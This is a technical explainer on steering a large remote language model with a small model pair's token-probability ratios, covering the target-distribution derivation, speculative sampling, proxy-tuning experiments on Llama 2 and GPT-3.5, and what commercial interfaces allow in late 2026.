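# Steering a large remote language model with a small local model's token probabilities

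## How a small model's probabilities can change a large model's output

Token-level steering methods change what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. The user runs two versions of a much smaller model, one that reflects a preference, such as a style of answering or a set of personal details, and one that does not. The two versions give different probabilities to some possible next words. These differences indicate which words the preference favours, and the method applies them to the large model's output.

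People usually adapt a language model by training it further, which adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), or by putting instructions and background into its prompt. Further training is expensive for a very large model, and impossible for a user when the developer keeps the weights private. Prompting doesn't require access to the weights, but the user has to send the background to whoever operates the model. *CoSteer* (2025) personalises a cloud model from the user's own device to avoid exposing that background. Steering by token probabilities doesn't require the large model's weights, and some versions work without putting any private text on the remote server. Below, "the large model" means the remote model that the user wants to steer, and P_L stands for its probabilities.

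### From logits to text

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes the prefix (the prompt plus every token written so far) and computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.64, 1.61 and 0, the exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, which sum to 20, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor.

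The software around the model then picks one token. It may sample at random in proportion to the probabilities or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the prefix, runs the model again, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

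This loop makes it possible to steer the model from outside. Before each token is chosen, the model produces a full list of probabilities, and another program can alter the choice. The chosen token then becomes part of the prefix, so changing a single token early in a reply can change what the rest of the text says, even if the large model writes everything after it unaided.

### Two ways to make the small pair

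The informed small model, P+, reflects the preference, and the plain small model, P-, is the same model without it. Researchers have built such pairs in two ways.

One method is to tune the small model and keep an untuned copy. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two possible cities. The small tuned model answers with a place, as the question requires, but gives the wrong city the highest probability. Dividing the tuned probabilities by the untuned ones shows that tuning raises the probability of places and lowers that of years. The large untuned model gives the right city much more probability than the wrong one, but also gives a good deal to the year. Multiplying its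 probabilities by these ratios lowers the year's probability and makes the right city the most likely answer.

The other way needs no training. *CoSteer* runs the same small model twice at every step, once with the user's query alone and once with the query plus a private profile or history. If a user edits the profile, the next token reflects the edit, whereas a tuned pair keeps the preference it learned until someone retrains it. The drawback is that the small model has to interpret the profile without help, and its size limits how well it can do this.

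Both cases use the probability ratio, P+ divided by P-, for each token. P+ alone reflects the preference along with everything else about the small model, including its weak knowledge and verbal habits. Most of that also affects P-, so dividing by P- largely cancels it. However, tuning or a long profile can also change the small model in ways unrelated to the preference, and those changes remain in the ratio.

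### Deriving the target distribution

The method also needs a limit on how far the ratio can change the large model's output. If it always chose the token with the highest ratio, it would lose the benefit of the large model's competence. A token whose probability rose from one in a million to 50 in a million has a ratio of 50, but it may still make no sense in the sentence. The rule for choosing tokens should therefore favor a high ratio and penalize departures from P_L.

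The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a candidate distribution π over the next token, it is

KL(π ‖ P_L) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / P_L(x) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when π equals P_L and positive otherwise. It becomes very large when π puts real weight on tokens that P_L makes nearly impossible, which is the kind of departure most likely to wreck a sentence.

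Write R(x) for the probability ratio P+(x)/P-(x). The aim is to find the π that maximises the expected log ratio minus the divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(x) log R(x) − KL(π ‖ P_L).

Putting both terms under one sum gives

J(π) = −Σ π(x) log( π(x) / (P_L(x) R(x)) ).

The product P_L(x)R(x) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Let Z, the normaliser, be its sum over all tokens, and let T(x) = P_L(x)R(x)/Z. Substituting Z·T(x) for the product turns the objective into

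J(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ T).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals T and positive otherwise, so T is the unique best choice. This target distribution is the large model's probabilities multiplied by the probability ratio and rescaled to sum to one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the same argument for any reward, applied to training a model on human preferences. The optimal probabilities are the reference model's probabilities times the exponential of the reward, rescaled to sum to 1. Setting the reward to log R and the reference to P_L gives T.

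A user may want more or less of the preference than this. The steering strength β multiplies the expected log ratio in the objective, and since β log R is the log of R to the power β, the same steps lead to

T(x) = P_L(x) · R(x)^β / Z,

with Z now the sum of the new products. At β = 0 the large model is unchanged. As β grows, the probability gathers on the tokens with the highest ratios. Readers who go on to the literature should watch the symbol: in Rafailov and colleagues' paper β is the weight on the divergence, so a large β there means weak steering, the inverse of the usage here.

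Steering software often works on logits. A logit is a log probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Softmax cancels that constant, so multiplying by a ratio of probabilities is equivalent to adding a difference of logits. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a proxy-tuning formula that adds the tuned small model's logits to the large model's and subtracts the untuned small model's. Applying softmax to the result gives the target distribution at β = 1.

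The derivation leaves two questions open, and much of the later evidence bears on them. The first is whether log R is a good reward. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is the optimum for the reward log(tuned/untuned), with the untuned model as reference. This makes the framework general, but it also means the mathematics cannot distinguish good tuning from bad. The second question is whether the small model's changes suit the large model. If the large model were identical to the plain small model, T at β = 1 would be exactly P+. For any other large model, the formula assumes that the preference would shift its log probabilities by the same amounts as it shifts the small model's, and only experiments can show how often this assumption holds.

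Mitchell and colleagues start from a formula for complete replies, in which the normaliser is a sum over every reply the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible replies of twenty tokens, so nobody can compute this sum. Mitchell and colleagues instead normalise at each token, which they describe as an approximation. This method scores a token by its own ratio and ignores what the token leads to, so a neutral opening word gets no boost even if it usually precedes preferred text.

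### A three-token example

Suppose a user asks for a dinner suggestion, the reply so far is "Tonight you could cook some", and only three tokens can follow. The small model's private prompt includes a note that the user is vegetarian, but the large model has no such note. With β = 1, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Token | P_L | P- | P+ | Ratio P+/P- | P_L × ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
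| chicken | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.233 | 0.318 |
| pasta | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.341 |
| tofu | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.341 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | | Z = 0.733 | 1 |

Tofu's probability rises from 5 to 34 percent, and chicken's falls from 70 to 32 percent. Pasta's probability also rises, even though its ratio is 1, because the products sum to less than 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises them all.

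The target is the best compromise under this objective. With natural logarithms, it scores −0.310, which is log Z, while the unchanged large model scores −0.689. Always writing "tofu" has the highest possible log ratio, 1.609, but its divergence of 2.996 lowers the score to −1.386.

Chicken still turns up in almost a third of the replies, which a vegetarian might object to. This is partly because the small model gives chicken 20 percent even with the note in front of it, and partly because the large model initially leans strongly toward chicken. Raising β to 2 squares the ratios to 1/9, 1 and 25, and the target becomes 0.049, 0.158 and 0.792. Chicken is now far below its share under P+, so a β above 1 can push the preference further than the informed small model's own distribution does. Halving β to 0.5 gives 0.528, 0.326 and 0.146, which makes chicken the most likely word again. No finite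 β reduces chicken's probability to zero, so a preference that amounts to a prohibition needs some other safeguard.

When the pair differs only in context, a token's ratio can also be read, by Bayes' rule, as the factor by which writing that token would multiply the probability that the note is present. For example, "tofu" makes the vegetarian note five times as probable, and "chicken" makes it a third as probable. The method therefore favours words that would be good evidence of the user's profile. This reading is exact only if the small model's probabilities for notes and replies are consistent with a single joint distribution, which is only roughly true of real models.

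### Speculative sampling

Several steering systems use methods from speculative sampling (also called speculative decoding). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced the technique to make large models faster rather than to steer them. When a large model produces a token, the hardware spends most of the time moving the model's weights through memory. Scoring several tokens that are already written takes about as long as producing one, so a small model can quickly write a few tokens ahead and the large model can check them all in a single run.

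Let p be the large model's distribution at some position and q the small model's. The procedure is:

1. The small model writes a short run of draft tokens, sampling each from q.
2. The large model computes p at every position of the run at once.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the run and draws a replacement from the positive part of p minus q, that is, from max(0, p(x) − q(x)) rescaled to sum to one.
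5. If every draft token passes, the software samples one more from p, which the large model has already computed.

A drafted token always passes if its probability under q is no higher than under p. Otherwise it passes with probability p/q, and the replacement step makes up the shortfall for tokens whose probability is too low under q. The output therefore follows p exactly, however poor the drafts are.

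A token x can come out in two ways. The small model may draft it and the test accept it, which happens with probability

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Or the test may reject the draft, whatever it was, and the replacement draw may produce x. Summing the first expression over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, Σ min(p, q), so the probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q). Because p sums to one, this equals Σ (p − min(p, q)), which is Σ max(0, p − q). That is the very quantity by which the replacement distribution was rescaled. The two cancel, and the second route contributes max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two routes,

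min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The acceptance rate, Σ min(p, q), equals one minus the total variation distance between the distributions p and q. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, and p and q each sum to one, so Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|, where ½ Σ |p − q| is the total variation distance.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the drafts. On a set of programming problems, drafting cut the average time per token from 14.1 to 5.73 milliseconds, and Chinchilla solved 47.0 percent of the problems with drafting and 45.1 percent without. On a summarisation task, drafting nearly doubled the speed, and the quality score was 0.114 with drafting and 0.112 without. Small differences like these are expected between two random samples from the same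 distribution.

The guarantee is an obstacle to steering. If the informed small model writes the draft in the dinner example, q is P+ and p is P_L, and the acceptance rate is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.50. The small model drafts "tofu" half the time, but only one in ten of those drafts passes the test. Every replacement is "chicken", the only token that is less likely under P+ than under P_L. The final probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the same as the large model's own, so the vegetarian note has not changed the output. It has only slowed generation, since drafts from the plain small model would have passed 90 percent of the time. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to switch among seven specialised drafting models according to the subject, which changes only the speed.

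The guarantee holds for any distribution used as p, so if p is the target distribution, the output follows it. In the example, drafts from P+ would then pass 84 percent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues did this with their tuned pair, using the small tuned model to write drafts for the reweighted large model, and sampled almost 2.5 times faster than by reweighting token by token.

Changing the test itself, even to simplify it slightly, breaks the guarantee. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, mention a common shortcut in which the software replaces a rejected token by drawing from p itself. In the dinner example, that would leave "chicken" at 0.55 and raise "tofu" to 0.075. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, analyses looser tests used for speed, such as accepting any draft token whose probability is close enough to that of the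 large model's most likely token. The resulting drift is a drawback for someone who wants only speed, but a designer can also alter the acceptance rule on purpose to keep a preference that the standard test would remove.

### Three operations and three levels of access

The systems in this field combine three operations, which are worth distinguishing because papers often call all of them "steering".

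Reweighting every token means computing the target distribution at each step and picking the next token from it. This applies the preference at every position, including the many where it is irrelevant and the ratio is mostly noise.

In draft testing, one model writes a draft and a rule involving the other model determines what is kept. Whether the output shifts towards the preference depends only on that rule. In the dinner example, the note has no effect when the rule uses P_L for p, and it has its full effect when the rule uses the target distribution instead.

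Another method keeps most of the large model's text and replaces only selected tokens with the small model's. A simple rule is to replace a token wherever the large model's top probability falls below a cutoff. In the dinner example, the top probability is 0.70. With a cutoff of 0.8, the informed small model chooses the word, and "tofu" appears half the time. With a cutoff of 0.6, the large model chooses it, and "tofu" stays at 5 percent. This method doesn't use the ratio, so it needs no plain small model. But without the plain model to cancel them out, the small model's gaps in knowledge affect the text along with the preference.

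Which of these a user can carry out depends on what the large model's operator reveals. Using a model only through its outputs is called black-box access, and it has three levels. With all token probabilities, the user can compute the target distribution exactly, provided that the small pair shares the large model's vocabulary. With only the top few, such as the five per step that Liu, Han and colleagues had from GPT-3.5, the user can reorder the listed tokens but has no P_L for any other token, however high its ratio. With text alone, the user sees which token the large model chose but not how probable the alternatives were, and can only keep that token or replace it.

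## Tuning Llama 2 by proxy

Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, was convenient for testing the target distribution because anyone could run the models and read all their token probabilities. Meta published each size in two versions, an untuned "base" model and a "chat" model tuned for dialogue, so researchers could compare a steered large model with the same model tuned directly. Llama 2 is now several generations out of date, and its scores don't show what current models can do, but the comparisons still matter because later systems build on the same formula.

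### Earlier uses of the formula

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from continuing harmless prompts with toxic text. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another on comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. They then multiplied GPT-2's probabilities by the ratio of the first copy's probabilities to the second's, with a steering strength of 2. The denominator therefore came from a model of the behaviour they wanted to avoid, whereas later work uses an untuned model there.

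They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and scored them with an automatic classifier. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52 to 13 percent when the two steering models were as large as the model they steered, and to 12 percent when they came from the smallest version of GPT-2. The small pair reduced fluency more. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 25 to 32 with the large pair and to 38 with the small one. Human raters saw less of a difference than the classifier did, picking the steered text as the less toxic of two continuations only 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2's own. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, although its interface gave access to only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Reweighting those tokens cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, as scored by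 the classifier, from 52 to 11 percent.

A second experiment, on sentiment, shows why the formula uses a ratio. A model tuned on positive film reviews tended to write about films whatever the prompt. A model tuned on negative reviews should have the same bias, so dividing by its probabilities cancels much of it. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 steered by the pair wrote positive continuations 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the positive-review model alone, and its text was more fluent.

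### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

In October 2023 Mitchell and colleagues used the formula, which they called emulated fine-tuning, to study two stages of training separately: pretraining on a vast body of text, then tuning on a much smaller set of examples or human judgements. The formula lets the two stages come from models of different sizes. Mitchell's team combined a large base model with the changes that tuning had made to a small one, and also tried the reverse, in the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in answers to 256 prompts from each of two collections, and estimated how likely a very critical user was to be fully satisfied.

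Combining a large model's pretraining with a small model's tuning scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy, on a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. The gains in helpfulness were smaller. Combining small pretraining with large tuning improved mainly helpfulness. This suggests that knowledge depends more on the scale of pretraining, and helpfulness more on the scale of tuning. Steering a large model with a pair of small ones would therefore probably retain much of the large model's knowledge but add less helpfulness than tuning the large model directly.

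The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure of 0.7. GPT-4 and paid annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any factual error in only 61 of 100 cases, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them. This supports using GPT-4 as the judge, but the sample was small and they assessed it themselves.

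*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a program has to be to bring a given model up to a given score on a task. Pretrained models could reach strong scores, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After tuning, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. So pretraining supplies most of the ability and tuning makes it easy to use, which is roughly what the formula assumes. However, the small model's tuning may still not supply everything the large model needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that critics of the view that tuning is superficial have found many tasks on which scores keep rising even after a great deal of tuning.

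### Steering the 13B and 70B models

In January 2024 Liu, Han and colleagues tested the formula as a practical substitute for tuning, and called it proxy-tuning. The formula, s_L + s₊ − s₋, adds the logits of the large model and the tuned small model, then subtracts those of the untuned small model. It can also be grouped as s₊ + (s_L − s₋), which is the tuned small model plus whatever a larger pretraining run adds. The steered model should therefore beat the tuned small model alone, since otherwise the user has no reason to involve the large one.

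The informed small model was the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, or weights (7B for short), and the plain small model was the 7B base version. The pair steered the 13B and 70B base models on four sets of questions:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of wins.
- GSM consists of arithmetic word problems, scored on the final number.
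- ToxiGen prompts contain lists of hateful statements about a demographic group, and a classifier checks whether the model adds another.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The models answered them once in their own words, scored for being both true and informative, and once as multiple choice.

The chat model received prompts in its own dialogue format and, on TruthfulQA, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) that called for honest and safe answers. The base models received neither, so the probability ratio on TruthfulQA reflects the extra instruction as well as tuning.

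### What the 88 percent average hides

Liu, Han and colleagues report that steering closed 88.1 percent of the gap at 70B, averaged over the five scores. Their table gives the following figures, with the gap closed worked out for each row:

| Test | Untuned 70B | Steered 70B | Directly tuned 70B | 7B chat alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins (%) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 | 97% |
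| ToxiGen, toxic replies (%, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers (%) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 121% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 65% |
| GSM, correct (%) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 | 53% |

The rows average 87.3 percent, slightly below the reported figure. Steering nearly matched or beat direct tuning when the model had to respond helpfully, decline to continue a hateful list or avoid stating a falsehood. It did much worse when the model had to work out an answer or choose the right one. The 121 percent for open TruthfulQA answers partly offsets the 53 percent for arithmetic, and capping each row at 100 percent lowers the average to 83 percent.

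The baseline also makes the method look better than it is. An untuned model often doesn't answer the question. Asked to name actors who started on Broadway, the 13B base model repeated a line until it reached the length limit. Getting a model to answer like an assistant therefore closes much of the gap on AlpacaFarm, and the 7B chat model already does this. If the 7B chat model's scores replace the steered model's in the calculation, the "gap closed" is still 76 percent on average. Steering the 70B model with it raised that average by only 11 points. The largest gain over the 7B chat model was on GSM, from 23.0 to 32.0 percent, but the directly tuned 70B model scored 51.8.

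Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge better than direct tuning, which changes the weights and can damage what they store. As evidence, they report that the steered 70B model's open answers on TruthfulQA were true 92.3 percent of the time, against 85.8 percent for the directly tuned model. The steered model's answers were informative almost as often (92.8 against 93.8 percent), so avoiding questions more often can't explain most of the difference. But the steered model chose the correct option 9 points less often than the directly tuned one on the multiple-choice version, where preserving more knowledge should also have helped.

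By the same calculation, steering also closed less of the arithmetic gap as the large model grew, falling from 77 percent on GSM at 13B to 53 percent at 70B. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the share fell from 82 percent to 65 percent. Direct tuning improved the 70B model in ways that steering with the 7B pair didn't.

Newer models show a similar limit on reasoning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) steered a 32B Qwen model with a 1.5B model tuned to write long chains of reasoning. On six tests of mathematics, science and coding, this closed 45 percent of the average gap between the untuned 32B model and one tuned directly on 1,000 examples, and 30 percent of the gap to one tuned on 800,000. The steered model still beat both the untuned large model and the small reasoning model on every test.

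The large model can contribute much more than it did with Llama 2. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a 1B pair from another family. On GSM, with five worked examples in the prompt, the steered model scored 76.6 percent, compared with 55.3 for Llama alone and 51.9 for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, the steered model and the small tuned model both scored 33.5 percent. These results fit Mitchell and colleagues' finding that the large model adds ability while the small one sets the level of helpfulness. Hayase and colleagues don't report scores for a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so the gap closed can't be calculated from their figures.

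### Code and single-task tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues also tried pairs in which the informed small model had a more specialised skill. For code, this was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on programs. The code score estimates how often at least one of ten attempts passes a problem's tests. For trivia questions (TriviaQA) and arithmetic (GSM again), they tuned the 7B model themselves on each task's training examples, and tuned the 13B and 70B models the same way for comparison.

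| Test | Large model | Untuned | Steered | Directly tuned | 7B specialist alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval (code) | 13B | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| CodexEval (code) | 70B | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 68.9 |
| DS-1000 (code) | 13B | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| DS-1000 (code) | 70B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 53.6 |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 55.8 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 55.8 |
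| GSM | 13B | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 40.6 |
| GSM | 70B | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 40.6 |

On code, the steered 13B model did worse than the 7B specialist on both tests. The steered 70B model beat the specialist by 1.8 points on CodexEval but lost to it by 3.0 on DS-1000, and it closed only about 30 percent of the gap to a directly tuned 70B model. Liu, Han and colleagues explain this with the second grouping of the formula, in which the difference between the large and small base models represents what larger-scale general pretraining adds. They suspect that this doesn't help a model already specialised in code. In most of these cases, a user would have been better off running the 7B specialist alone, which also takes much less compute.

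The single-task results are better. The steered 70B model beat the 7B specialist by 7 points on trivia and 13 on arithmetic, and closed 98 and 76 percent of the respective gaps. It also picked up formats that a base model would almost never produce. The GSM training answers put the final result after four hash marks, and so did over 99.7 percent of the steered models' answers. But answers in the correct format could still contain wrong arithmetic. In a problem about a woman who bakes with four of her ducks' eggs each day, the steered 13B model multiplied 4 by 7, subtracted 28 from 13 to get 15, and gave a correctly formatted final answer of 30 instead of 18.

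Even the 98 percent for trivia depends on which tuned model is the reference. Liu, Han and colleagues also tuned the 70B model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and it scored 75.3, well above the 63.1 from full tuning. Measured against the LoRA model, steering closed 58 percent of the gap. LoRA also beat steering on arithmetic at 70B, though not at 13B. But LoRA requires access to the large model's weights, and training with it at 70B took about 15 times as long as training the 7B specialist. Liu, Han and colleagues also ran a limited steering test on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Steering slows generation, however. With the three models running one after another, generation took about 1.5 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 70B, and about 2.4 times as long at 13B. Running them in parallel on three processors removed most of the delay.

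### Which tokens moved

To find out what steering changes, Liu, Han and colleagues compared the 13B base model with its steered version. At each token, they took the probability the steered model gave its top choice and subtracted the probability the base model gave the same token. In GSM solutions, the average increase was 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to decide what to calculate, and 0.056 for tokens to the right, where it writes the result. They conclude that the method contributes more to setting out the reasoning than to producing facts. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that even an untuned model may give "13" a high probability once "16 − 3 =" is on the page, which leaves little room for steering to increase it.

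On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most were mostly stylistic. They included "Here", "Additionally", "There" and "While", typically at the start of phrases like "There is no scientific" and "While some people may". "Common" also rose, mostly in "is a common myth", as did "provide" in "I cannot provide". With these phrases, the model challenges a misleading question or declines to answer it, which is much of what the test rewards.

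Steering changed the most probable token at only 13.5 percent of positions on GSM and 24.6 percent on ToxiGen, with the other tests in between. The changes were most frequent at the beginning of an answer. This suggests that steering only where it would change the token could save compute, but steering just the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

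*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, reports a similar pattern for direct tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers are correct. The team compared a 32B Qwen model before and after two versions of this training, and found almost no change in the probabilities at more than 83 percent of positions in one case and more than 98 percent in the other. Changes clustered at the start of answers, and the unchanged positions mostly held numerals and mathematical symbols. Unlike Liu, Han and colleagues, the team also tested whether the changed tokens mattered. Inserting a small share of the tuned model's tokens into the untuned model's text recovered the gains in accuracy, and the opposite swap removed them. When the team instead tuned the model to imitate example answers, the probabilities shifted at many more positions.

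### Changing the steering strength

The main Llama 2 experiments all used β = 1. In a separate TruthfulQA test, Liu, Han and colleagues varied β from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of true answers kept rising with β, while the share of informative answers peaked at β = 0.4 and then declined. They suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, but too much makes it more likely to decline to answer. Users can therefore set β according to whether they care more about getting informative answers or avoiding false ones, without retraining anything.

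The best value also depends on the pair. For sentiment, Liu, Sap and colleagues settled on 3.2. Above that, fluency kept falling but positivity rose little. Zhang and colleagues found that 1.0 worked best for reasoning and used it for all their model pairs.

A single strength setting can't independently adjust two preferences that the same pair of models has learned together. To control them separately, Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their log ratios in different proportions. Changing the proportions moved the answers smoothly between the two aims. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one made the answers more helpful at a given rate of harmful ones.

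## Steering GPT-3.5 through its interface, and what interfaces allow now

The Llama 2 experiments relied on the probability of every token, which commercial providers rarely share. Liu, Han and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-3.5, a closed model, using only what OpenAI's interface returned to customers.

### A test on news questions

GPT-3.5's training data reportedly stopped in September 2021, and the team wanted to steer the model towards later news. The interface limited them in two ways. At each step, it returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also started a new reply with every request, so the team couldn't send back a partial answer ending in a steered token and ask for the next one, which limited them to one-token answers.

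They therefore used multiple-choice questions, which the model can answer with a single letter. Their test set, RealtimeQA, had 3,531 questions from news sites, dating from June 2022 to December 2023. For each question, they multiplied GPT-3.5's probabilities for A, B, C and D by the small pair's ratios and took the letter with the highest result. They left out the 1.8 percent of questions for which none of the four letters appeared in the top five.

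| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on news articles | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5, steered by the two Llama models | 56.5 |

Steering added 2.3 points, or about 80 more correct answers, which was a statistically significant gain. The two models used to steer GPT-3.5, one trained and one untuned, were both far worse than it at the task. What the trained model had learned in training still helped the stronger model.

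However, the test favored the small model. Liu, Han and colleagues searched Google for ten articles on each test question and trained the informed small model on the results. They call this model an "oracle" and say a realistic version would learn from web pages published after 2021, which would have needed more computing power. A user who trained a small model on general news would probably gain less. The team didn't report how GPT-3.5 performs with the ten articles in its prompt, the obvious alternative for anyone who already has them. They also had no directly tuned GPT-3.5 for comparison, so it's impossible to calculate how much of the gap to direct tuning the method closed.

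### Tokens missing from the list

Even if the interface had allowed longer answers, a list of five tokens would have limited the steering. Suppose that the vegetarian user from the earlier example asks for a dinner suggestion again, and the large model can now choose from its whole vocabulary. The interface shows these five tokens:

| Token | P_L | Ratio | P_L × ratio | Share after steering the list |
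|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 0.55 | 1/3 | 0.183 | 37% |
| pasta | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 41% |
| salmon | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 7% |
| rice | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 | 12% |
| beef | 0.04 | 1/3 | 0.013 | 3% |

"Tofu" has a ratio of 5, the highest of all, but it isn't on the list. The user knows only that its probability is at most 0.04, since otherwise it would have displaced "beef". If the probability is 0.03 and every other unlisted token has a ratio of 1, tofu's share of the target distribution is 23 percent. If the probability is 0.001, the share is just under 1 percent. The list is the same in both cases, and steering from it gives tofu zero probability.

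Short lists are therefore better for discouraging words than for introducing them. A word that the large model is likely to write will usually be on the list, so the user can lower its probability. This may be why the earlier experiment on GPT-3 Ada still removed most toxic continuations, even though it could reweight only 100 tokens. A format that the large model would almost never produce, such as the four hash marks in the arithmetic experiments, would usually be missing from the list, so the user couldn't raise its probability.

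Some interfaces offer another way to reach these tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting called logit bias. The user sends a number between −100 and 100 for each chosen token, and the server adds it to that token's logit before sampling. Steering amounts to adding β times the log ratio to each logit, so a user could send those amounts as biases and obtain the target distribution without seeing any of the large model's probabilities. In the original three-token example, a bias of +1.61 on "tofu" and −1.10 on "chicken" would be enough.

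This has two problems. The server applies the same biases throughout a reply, but the ratios change at every token, so the user would have to request one token at a time and continue from the partial reply. The biases also reveal part of what the user may want to keep private, and a provider that sees a request to favour "tofu" over "chicken" can guess the rest of it.

### What OpenAI's interface allowed in late 2026

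In late November 2026, the same reference page listed a maximum of 20 log-probabilities per token, four times as many as in the GPT-3.5 test. Support varies by model, according to the page, and OpenAI's newer models mostly offer less of it than GPT-3.5 did.

The restriction is tied to reasoning, the text that many recent models generate before the visible answer. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but they return log-probabilities only when reasoning is turned off.

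Users also can't steer the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, customers can receive the reasoning tokens in encrypted form and send them back in a later turn, but they can't read or edit them. Steering every word of the visible answer would still leave the reasoning unchanged, and the model may have reached a conclusion by the time the answer begins.

Continuing a partial reply is difficult too. The same page describes the assistant messages in a request as replies from earlier interactions, so they serve as conversation history rather than as an unfinished reply to complete. OpenAI's older text-completion interface suited steering better because it continued whatever text it received. In 2023 OpenAI labelled that interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it.

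Logit bias may not be available on reasoning models either. In August 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported on all the OpenAI reasoning models it sells access to through Azure, its cloud service.

The table shows which of the three steering operations each kind of access permits. The OpenAI rows are based on the documentation as of late November 2026.

| Model and setting | Probabilities returned | Reweight every token | Test drafts against the large model's probabilities | Replace tokens where the large model is unsure |
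|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning | None | No | No | No |
| The same three models, without reasoning | Up to 20 per token | Only for one-token answers | No | Can find such tokens, but has no documented way to continue after a replacement |
| An open-weight model on the user's own server | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

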